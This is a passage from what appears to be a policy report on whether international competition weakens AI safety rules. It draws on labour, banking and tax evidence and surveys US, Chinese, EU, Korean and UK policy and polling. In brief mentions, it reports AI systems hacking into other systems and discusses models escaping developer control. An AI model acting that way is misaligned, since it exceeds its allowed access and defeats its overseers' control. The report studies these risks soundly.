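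The effect was strongest where standards were already weak. Among those countries, a typical fall in the others' scores lowered a country's own score by 5.1%. Among countries with stronger standards, only enforcement fell in response, by 0.8%.

These results are open to doubt. The method can't distinguish countries that weaken their standards together from countries that improve them together, so Davies and Vadlamannati infer a race to the bottom from the downward trend in scores. The link also became strongly negative when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. They argue that this is an artefact of how they calculated the average, since a country with a high score always faces a lower average among the others. Their explanation is reasonable, but the results still depend heavily on technical choices.

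Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, made different choices and found no race to the bottom. They studied 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. They gave more weight to competitors that exported similar products in large amounts. They then looked only at years in which a country's competitors had, on the whole, become worse at protecting union rights. The estimated response was close to zero in both datasets, and in one of them it was in the opposite direction from what a race to the bottom would produce. They also found no evidence of regulatory chill.

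Davies and Vadlamannati had competition for foreign investment in mind, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition between exporters, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Governments may give up more to attract a company that could go elsewhere than to help companies they already have. But Im and McLaren, whose preliminary tests also covered foreign investment, found no strong evidence of an effect, so it is unsettled whether even competition for investment weakens rules.

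### Bank capital

Of these examples, bank rules are the most similar to AI safety rules, because they are meant to prevent rare disasters that can spread to other countries. A bank's capital is roughly the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers often consider it expensive.

In the early 1980s, the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling while risks were rising, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. The US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital but worried that they would lose business to foreign banks with looser rules. In 1983 it passed a law partly meant to make regulators seek higher requirements jointly with other countries, as Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. This led to the Basel accord of 1988,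 which set a common minimum for capital of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed the results for the Basel Committee, which had written the accord. Average capital ratios in the G10 group of rich countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They rose most in countries that had started near or below 8%, which suggests that the accord helped, although pressure from investors may explain part of the increase. Banks also found ways around the rules. By March 1998, the ten largest American banking groups had packaged about $200 billion of non-mortgage loans into securities. Selling loans in this way could reduce the capital a bank had to hold by more than it reduced the bank's risk.

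The accord did not remove all the differences between countries. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the foreign loans and other assets of banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Other things being equal, these assets grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, a large difference given that the average growth rate was 2.9%. But lax rules attracted much more money to rich countries that protected property and lenders' rights than to other countries.

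This shows that banks moved, which is only the first step of a race to the bottom. Houston and colleagues also note that most countries tightened their restrictions on banks' activities over the period. Strict rules may still have achieved less than they seemed to. Boyer and Kempf (2016) argue in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency of Banking Regulation* that the main problem is that regulators can't control risk efficiently when banks can invest anywhere in the world, rather than weaker standards.

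In a more recent case, governments reacted to one another openly. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on stricter standards, known as Basel III. The United States planned to apply the last part of the standards from July 2025 but delayed it after banks objected. Banking Exchange reports that the British regulator then reconsidered its timetable and cited US uncertainty as a reason.

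The European Union (EU) had already postponed its rules on trading risk by a year when the European Commission (2025) proposed another year's delay in June 2025, citing further delays abroad. The EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, called such hesitation worrying and said the EU "shall not participate in a race", EUbusiness reported. A year later the Commission decided to put off the full rules for three more years to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters. The stated reason, in the text of the measure published by the Council of the EU, is that banks can easily sell these services across borders.

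In March 2026, American regulators proposed rules that would cut the capital large banks must hold by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised it by 20% (中财网, 2026, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*). On 1 December, a senior Federal Reserve official told Congress to expect a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

This is good evidence of regulatory chill, because officials delayed the rules and gave foreign competition as their reason. It is weaker evidence that competition started the process, since American banks had been lobbying against the rules at home. The delays also postponed planned increases in safety, and most of the earlier Basel III rules took effect in the EU on schedule.

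### Corporate tax

Competition has had its clearest effect on corporate tax. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their tax rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by about 7 points on average. They found this response only among countries without capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders. They conclude that removing these controls explains almost all of the fall in rates that their model predicts.

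The average corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019 across the countries and territories in the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026). It then levelled off and was 21.2% in 2026. RegFollower (2024) reports that more than 140 governments have agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinational companies, and that the OECD has suggested anticipation of this minimum helped to stabilise rates. Anticipation can't be the whole explanation, because the average had already reached 21.2% in 2020, a year before the agreement.

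Economic competition probably weakens safety rules less than the evidence on taxes suggests. Every profitable company prefers a lower tax rate, and officials can easily compare rates. Dropping a safety rule, by contrast, leaves voters less protected and can make customers less confident.

### Why small countries undercut large ones

*Jeux Sans Frontieres*, by Kanbur and Keen (1993), explains why small countries often have low taxes. In a simple version of their model, people shop wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. Suppose Arden has 8 million shoppers and Cass has 2 million, spread evenly over the 12 miles from the border to the far end of each country. Travel costs $1 a mile, everyone buys one item, and prices differ only by the tax.

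If Cass cuts its tax by $1, it loses $1 on each of its own 2 million shoppers but can attract customers from a country of 8 million. With the same cut, Arden would lose $1 on far more people and could attract far fewer. In equilibrium, Cass charges $6 and Arden charges $9. The 2 million people in Arden who live within three miles of the border, a quarter of its population, shop in Cass.

| | Tax in Cass | Tax in Arden | Shoppers crossing | Revenue in Cass | Revenue in Arden |
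|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $6 | $9 | 2 million | $24 million | $54 million |
| Same tax in both | $9 | $9 | None | $18 million | $72 million |
| Minimum tax of $9 | $9 | $10.50 | 1 million | $27 million | $73.5 million |

Cass would reject a single tax rate of $9 because it would lose its cross-border customers. But a minimum rate of $9 would leave both countries better off. Arden would respond by raising its own tax to $10.50, so Cass would keep half of those customers and tax them at a higher rate. The difference in size also hurts Arden, the larger country. If both countries had 5 million shoppers, each would charge $12 and raise $60 million, more than Arden raises with 8 million shoppers and no agreement.

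A small state could have a similar incentive with AI. If it hosts a data centre where a foreign company trains a dangerous model, it gets rent, jobs and tax revenue that are large for its economy, while nearly all the people at risk live elsewhere. It also has few developers of its own that would have followed a stricter rule.

However, a shopper can cross a border much more easily than an AI developer. To attract one, a small state would need electricity, advanced chips and, in many cases, an American export licence for the chips. Houston and colleagues' results suggest that reliable courts would also help. The states best placed to undercut others are therefore probably rich and well run, and even they are more likely to attract training runs than whole laboratories.

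### Which conditions apply to AI

In these fields, rules were most at risk when business could move easily, enforcement was weak, much of the harm fell abroad, or no single market was large enough to set the standard. Not all of these conditions apply to AI, and some apply more to developing a model than to putting it into use.

| Condition | AI development | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Business can move | Partly | Companies can, but their customers can't |
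| Enforcement is weak | Probably | Less so |
| Harm falls abroad | Yes, for the worst accidents | Depends on the use |
| No dominant market | The United States leads, with China close behind | Several large markets |

Company mobility matters less between the United States and China than the theory assumes. Neither government expects to attract a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek from the other country, and each mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead. This is more like the competition between exporters studied by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, who found no effect on labour rights.

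Competition over AI also resembles the competition between European and American banks, in which foreign rivalry delayed safety rules. Banking is probably a better guide to AI than labour rights are. In both banking and AI, a few large companies deal directly with regulators, and the rules impose costs now to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Labour rights, by contrast, affect millions of workers every day, and many of them belong to unions that can fight back.

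Rules are harder to enforce while a model is being developed, because a laboratory can shorten a test or use a risky model internally without outsiders noticing. Once the model is on sale, researchers, journalists and foreign governments can test it. The labour evidence suggests that a government under pressure may stop enforcing a law without repealing it, so the number of inspectors and investigations can be more informative than the text of the law.

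An AI model could harm people in any country before its release, if it escapes or is stolen, or afterward, if criminals use it against them. But when a deployed product mostly hurts its own users, their government can restrict it without waiting for the developer's government to act.

The California effect is therefore more likely in deployment. A company that wants customers in a large market has to follow that market's rules wherever it trained its model. The EU is relying on this with its AI rules, although it has delayed some of them. But software is easier to adapt than a car. A developer can add a warning or block a feature for European users alone, so a rule that requires such changes need not spread. A requirement to test the model itself before release is more likely to spread, because training a separate model for each market would be wasteful and the test results are useful everywhere.

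This also gives a large market some influence over developers abroad who want to sell there. It gives no influence over military systems or models that a company keeps for its own research, so the country where the developer works has to set the rules for those. The United States could require strict tests of most of the world's leading models with little fear that small states would lure the laboratories away, but the rule would not bind Chinese developers who don't sell to Americans.

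## How governments weigh AI growth against AI safety rules

The fifth premise is that governments respond to the race by putting growth ahead of safety rules. Officials often talk as if this were true, but since 2023 most of the governments in the table have relaxed or delayed some AI rules while tightening or keeping others.

| | Relaxed or delayed | Tightened or kept |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Ended a duty to report safety tests (2025) | Forced two Anthropic models off the market (2026) |
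| US states | | California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers (2025) |
| China | Dropped general licensing from its draft chatbot rules (2023) | Kept security assessments for public services (2023) |
| European Union | Postponed rules for high-risk uses (2026) | Applied rules to general-purpose models (2025) |
| South Korea | Held off fines for at least a year (2026) | Brought a general AI law into force (2026) |
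| United Kingdom | Put off a promised bill (2025) | |

Fear of a foreign rival is only one possible reason for the decisions in the middle column. Companies may have lobbied for them, or the rules may have cost too much to follow. Some officials dislike regulation regardless of what other countries do.

### Deregulation in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of very large AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Ideology explains the repeal better than rivalry with China does. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The passage did not mention China. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a new order that made "global AI dominance" the official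 aim, and rivalry with China soon became the main public argument for deregulation.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. It directs agencies to look for rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it federal money for AI. It also calls for research on understanding and controlling models, and for government tests of the national security risks. The plan did not itself repeal any safety rules or require anything new of the laboratories.

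In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers used the prospect of uneven gains to argue for deregulation. The conclusion of its Great Divergence report, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, presents deregulation and technology exports as the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

The Council's figures for the American lead give this conclusion little support. Many of them describe 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, so repealing it can't have created the lead. The order was fairly light, though, so this doesn't show that stricter rules would be harmless.

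The Council also has no estimate of the prize gap, the kind of uneven gain that could give the United States a reason to drop a safety test. It is also unclear whether a short delay would reduce growth much. Nextgov/FCW reports that the economist Tara Sinclair said at a Brookings event that AI would take closer to 20 or 30 years to be really transformative. If she is right, a few months of testing would have little effect on growth.

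The Trump administration has had more trouble removing state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California passed a law that September requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor still signed a safety law for frontier developers later that month.

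Since a president can't repeal a state law, the administration also turned to Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in the policy database AGORA.

Support for overriding state AI laws is not in itself evidence that someone wants less safety. Officials often argue that strict state laws would help China, but there are other reasons to want a single national rule. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, argues that developing frontier models is clearly interstate commerce and so a matter for federal law. A federal law could also be strict. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI proposed a federal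 law in June 2026 that would build on recent and pending state laws.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

By May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It was responding to advances in the technology. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that could find software security flaws extraordinarily fast, and had kept it from the public because of the danger.

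In early June, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that companies now face licensing in practice.

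The US government took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days, which it would not have done if it cared only about speed. This is the best American evidence against the fifth premise.

However, rivalry may have been part of the motive. Export controls restrict what foreigners can use, and a tool for finding software flaws is especially dangerous in the hands of a hostile state, so caution and competition both favored restriction. A model that was likely to escape its developer's control but gave foreign users no special advantage would be a harder test of caution, because withdrawing it would slow the United States without denying China a weapon.

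According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration also finalised its new voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which results would stop a release or whether officials apply the same standard to every company, nor would they know if officials relaxed the standard after a Chinese success.

### The September 2026 debate over slowing down

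In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed similar views. Senior officials responded mainly by talking about China.

Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" warning of things that would not happen, and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for guardrails but said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He described losing America's lead as a national security threat. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes both men's remarks from American news reports.

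Two days later, Johnson added that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they create but also stressed staying ahead of China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

In these statements, officials come close to stating the fifth premise. But the statements did not change any rule, and rivalry may not have been decisive even for the people who made them. Trump also dismissed the danger, and someone who thinks a disaster will not happen has no reason to slow down, with or without a rival. Johnson's and Bessent's remarks are better evidence that rivalry mattered, because both accepted that AI needs some safeguards but still treated China as a reason to limit them.

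Amodei's position was closer to the officials' than the argument suggested. He said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, and he wanted tighter controls on chips. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. Both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about how much of its lead it could give up for safety. If American developers are six to eight months ahead, a two-month pause would leave them four to six months ahead, even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all.

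Chinese commentators noticed the common ground and judged it more harshly. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, saw the calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. Anthropic's training delay in November counts against his prediction, although the delay was short.

### Lobbying and the uses of China

Some critics think companies and their allies promoted the idea of a race to get what they wanted from Washington. Rivalry is a useful argument there. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues also cite several writers who blame American hawks and companies for much of the talk of a race.

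Politicians use the argument about an AI race with China for different purposes. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes how Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, pointed to China's new coal-fired power stations as a sign that America was about to lose the race. If politicians can cite China to argue for more power stations, more subsidies or fewer rules, then citing China doesn't explain why a politician chose one of these.

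The AI industry also has money to spend on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Donations on this scale probably help companies get policymakers' attention, but they aren't evidence of what the donors received in return.

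Lobbying by the leading laboratories can't easily explain the September replies, because several of their heads asked for a slowdown and officials refused. Other parts of the industry may have wanted the opposite. Chip companies earn more when laboratories build faster, and investors who have paid for data centres want them used. American policy therefore has no single cause. Ideology best explains the early deregulation and the danger from hacking best explains the controls of June 2026, though rivalry helped officials justify both.

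### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put in place four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
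3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking into others, a pressing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic reported such cases. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It is not legally binding and sets no penalties. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

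At the time, signatories and officials understood the accord very differently. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

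The accord also lets each company develop AI as fast as it likes, so Gan expects it won't affect the pace of the race. An audit doesn't change what a company gains by finishing first.

Companies in Gan's model also speed up when safety work improves, as they did when they had to spend more on it. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If the companies did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost.

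Making the four layers compulsory would not solve this problem, since each company could still choose its own speed. A voluntary pledge to slow down would not solve it either, because each company would gain by breaking it. Such a pledge might also violate competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Gan doesn't measure how well the audits would work, and they may matter more than the model suggests. An auditor who found a serious fault could persuade a company to delay a release, much as internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and it sets no penalty for releasing a model that does badly in an audit. The accord's value therefore depends on whether auditors and board committees are willing to confront the companies that pay them.

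Self-regulation suits both an administration that dislikes rules and companies that would rather write their own. Those preferences are enough to explain the accord's form without rivalry with China. Public pressure explains why the White House acted at all, since the hacking incidents had alarmed people and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

### China's rules for public services

China felt pressure to catch up after the launch of ChatGPT, but it regulated its own chatbots within months. The measures it issued in July 2023 require providers to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), China softened an earlier draft by dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate, but it kept the strict rules on content.

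Zeng (2025) explains in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders fear losing ground to the United States. They also feared that chatbots would threaten the ruling party's ideology and its hold on power. This threat to the party explains the rules, and the fear of falling behind helps explain why officials softened them. Chinese writers also use the language of rivalry. The computer scientist Wen Gao, for example, has called AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition among major powers.

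China's AI measures apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can develop a model for research or its own use without meeting them. This exemption could reflect rivalry with the United States or a concern mainly with public speech, and the exemption alone doesn't show which. ChatGPT is not officially available in China, so Chinese companies lose few customers at home under strict rules for public services, whereas strict rules for research could put them further behind American laboratories. But a government mainly concerned with public speech would also regulate public services and exempt research.

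China's rules are also hard to apply to the open-weight models it supports. A regulator can order a company to shut down a chatbot but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. China has accepted this because open models spread quickly, and its leaders most want AI to be widely used. According to Chan's (2026) testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, their goal is to use AI throughout the economy, not to build AGI. This goal gives them less reason to race for the frontier, but it doesn't necessarily make them careful about the models they help to spread.

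Attention to extreme risks grew in late 2026. In September, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control among the dangers. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. Unlike the framework, which is a policy document, the law would be binding. If it covered training as well as public services, it would fill the main gap in the present rules.

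Companies have also started to publish more about safety. According to an analysis cited by Thorbecke, developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for extreme risks. Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful new model closed. Chinese companies took these steps while they were still behind, though the race argument implies that they would be less cautious then.

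Thorbecke suggests that the Communist Party's desire for control is one reason to take the change seriously, since a party that guards its power has little to gain from AI that nobody can direct. This explanation doesn't depend on what the United States does, and it makes China's public statements a poor guide to its concerns. In September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the same month China added loss of control to its own list of risks.

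### The European Union's delay

The European Union is behind both the United States and China in frontier AI, and many of its leaders partly blame regulation. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that Europe was failing to turn its research into large technology companies, and that complicated rules made this harder. In September 2025, he called for pausing the next stage of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

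That stage covers high-risk uses, such as software that chooses job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers will have to assess the risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, but proposed its own delay in November. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys.

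The Commission chose the delay mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Without them, a company could spend a lot of money and still not know whether it had met the law. Cost and the late standards explain the length of the delay, while lobbying and Draghi's argument made it politically easier. Competition with the United States and China was part of the background, but the Commission was not trying to win a race to AGI.

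The EU kept the part of the law that deals most directly with extreme risks. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, and developers of the most capable models have also had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The agreement that postponed the high-risk rules also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

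The EU relaxed rules that mostly affect its own companies and kept rules that fall mainly on American ones. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how countries use such rules to protect their interests in international competition, and the EU's choices fit that description. A simpler explanation also fits. Europe has more reason than the US or China to want frontier developers to be careful, because it would share in the harm from an American or Chinese disaster while earning little of the profit.

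The race argument is incomplete. Being behind can lead a country to take risks with safety, but a country with little hope of reaching the frontier may regulate instead. The EU could move back towards risk-taking if it came to believe that its own developers had a real chance of getting there.

European officials may also overestimate how much the public wants lighter rules. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the Commission's strategy for making Europe an "AI continent" mentions citizens only six times, always as people who need training to use AI. Citizens in several countries told AlgoSoc in an April 2025 survey that they did not want governments to weaken AI rules.

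### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, but it has adopted a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Developers of very large models must manage safety risks, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. Further requirements apply to systems in sensitive fields such as health care.

South Korea's AI law is gentle by European standards. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too little to deter a large company from releasing a model early. In Davies and Vadlamannati's labour study, competition mainly weakened the enforcement of laws rather than the laws themselves. The same could happen in South Korea, although a grace period is also a normal way to introduce a complicated rule. Whether the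 government starts to issue fines in 2027 will be better evidence of how strictly it enforces the law than the text of the law is.

Britain has moved further from regulation. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After taking office, it put growth first. In January 2025, the government adopted a plan to expand data centres and the use of AI, and in February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The promised bill did not appear that year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration.

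If that report is right, an ally had more influence on British rules than a rival did. Britain wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, so when the United States deregulated, Britain had more to lose by regulating. This is closer to the competition for business that economists describe than to an arms race. Britain's institute still tests frontier models, and its findings on Kimi K3 show that the work is serious. But companies give it access voluntarily, so the institute can report a danger but cannot stop a release.

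### Whether talk of a rival lowers support for rules

American polls mostly suggest that voters care more about AI safety than about beating China, which gives governments less political reason to relax their rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey from autumn 2026 in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

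Some polls have asked people to choose between the two goals. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Even with this trade-off, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Respondents to a September Politico poll were more evenly split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to a summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

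The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Swartz asked about stricter rules, which people may think companies can follow without losing much time, while Politico asked about slowing down. A poll's sponsor can also affect its results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another survey with a result similar to Swartz's, but a coalition of artists campaigning for AI rules commissioned it.

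Americans care whether their country leads the world in developing AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, only 22% said this was not too important or not at all important (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a 2025 RAND survey, 37% rated American leadership as critical, the highest point on the scale. Older people and men rated it as more important than others did, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Many people evidently want both leadership and strict rules, and feel no need to choose between them unless a survey requires it.

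These polls don't show whether hearing about China changes people's minds. Testing that requires giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one such experiment, run before the launch of ChatGPT. Some Americans read that their country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, which had little effect on their views. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. The questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, but not safety rules for companies at home.

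Politicians might respond differently from the public. In late 2021, researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US about AI, varying the content at random. Some emails told a story about competition with China, others a story about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that stories like these raised engagement by about 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organisation sending it. Legislators were just as interested in ethical and social effects as in economic and geopolitical ones, whatever their party.

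This counts against the idea that politicians respond only to arguments about China. But Schiff and Schiff measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. A legislator who clicked on the story about China might then vote for either stricter or weaker rules.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries compared hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. In every country, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. On average, they also preferred government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones.

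To test directly whether rivalry weakens support for safety rules, researchers could ask half of a group of officials whether they support a rule such as compulsory testing before release, and ask the other half the same question after a sentence about China's progress. If the second half were clearly less supportive, the talk of rivalry in Washington would look more like a cause of weak rules and less like an excuse for them.

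## Sharing the gains and agreeing to hold back

If a wide gap between the prizes for first and second place makes countries race, a promise to share the prize should give them less reason to. Benefit sharing gives a country part of the gains from AI that another country developed. Each dollar the winner hands over narrows the gap by two dollars, because first place becomes worth a dollar less and second place a dollar more. In Abraham and colleagues' game, where first place is worth 100 and second place 40, a binding promise to hand over 6 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

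Both countries would have to make the promise before they knew who would win. They would also have to decide what to share:

| What the winner shares | What the other country gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its models | Much of the commercial benefit | The owner can switch off access |
| Computing power | The means to run models and perhaps train its own | It may help a rival catch up |
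| Revenue | Money to spend on anything | It doesn't protect against the winner's weapons |
| A joint project | Some control over the technology | The partners have to reveal what they know |

Foreign customers already get a good deal of value from American AI by paying for it. A treaty could guarantee their access, which a government can otherwise end quickly. The United States showed this in June 2026 when it forced two Anthropic models off the market. Computing power is safer to share if the chips stay in the owner's data centres, where the owner can monitor how others use them. Gan found that publishing all research would slow a race between companies, but this is also the most complete form of sharing and the hardest to reverse.

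### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a commitment by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the gains more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a safety race and find that it could also make the race safer.

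In the original race, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. The clause reduces enmity, because losers also value some of what the winner donates. If the winner donates a share t of the prize, the clause multiplies enmity by:

(1 − t)/(1 − td)

Here d measures how little the competitors value the donations. When d is 0, a donation is as good to them as winning the money themselves, and when d is 1, it is worthless to them. Suppose Arden leads Brill by 0.3, enmity is 1 and d is 0.4. A guaranteed win with no donation would be worth 1.

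| Share donated | Arden's safety level | Arden's expected payoff | Brill's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Arden gives away most of the prize and still does better, because it no longer has to take a 70% risk of disaster to stay ahead of Brill. With a larger lead of 0.9, Arden wouldn't accept such a large pledge, because it can expect 0.90 with no clause and only 0.68 with the 80% clause. A pledge of 16% would be enough for full safety at that lead, and Arden could expect 0.94. Bova and colleagues find that the clause benefits competitors most when the race is most dangerous, and that competitors rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

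The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so nobody has to sign alone. But its effect on safety depends on who receives the money. If the winner paid it all to Cass, and neither Arden nor Brill cared about Cass, d would be 1 and the race would be as dangerous as before, although Cass would get some compensation for the shared harm it risks.

### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower stops trying to win. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs.

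In their model, which they describe as preliminary, two states build up knowledge of basic AI one discovery at a time. Each discovery is useful immediately, but research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to transformative AI. The state that gets there first receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

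Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so its lead stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to come first, the follower gets technology without paying for research, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

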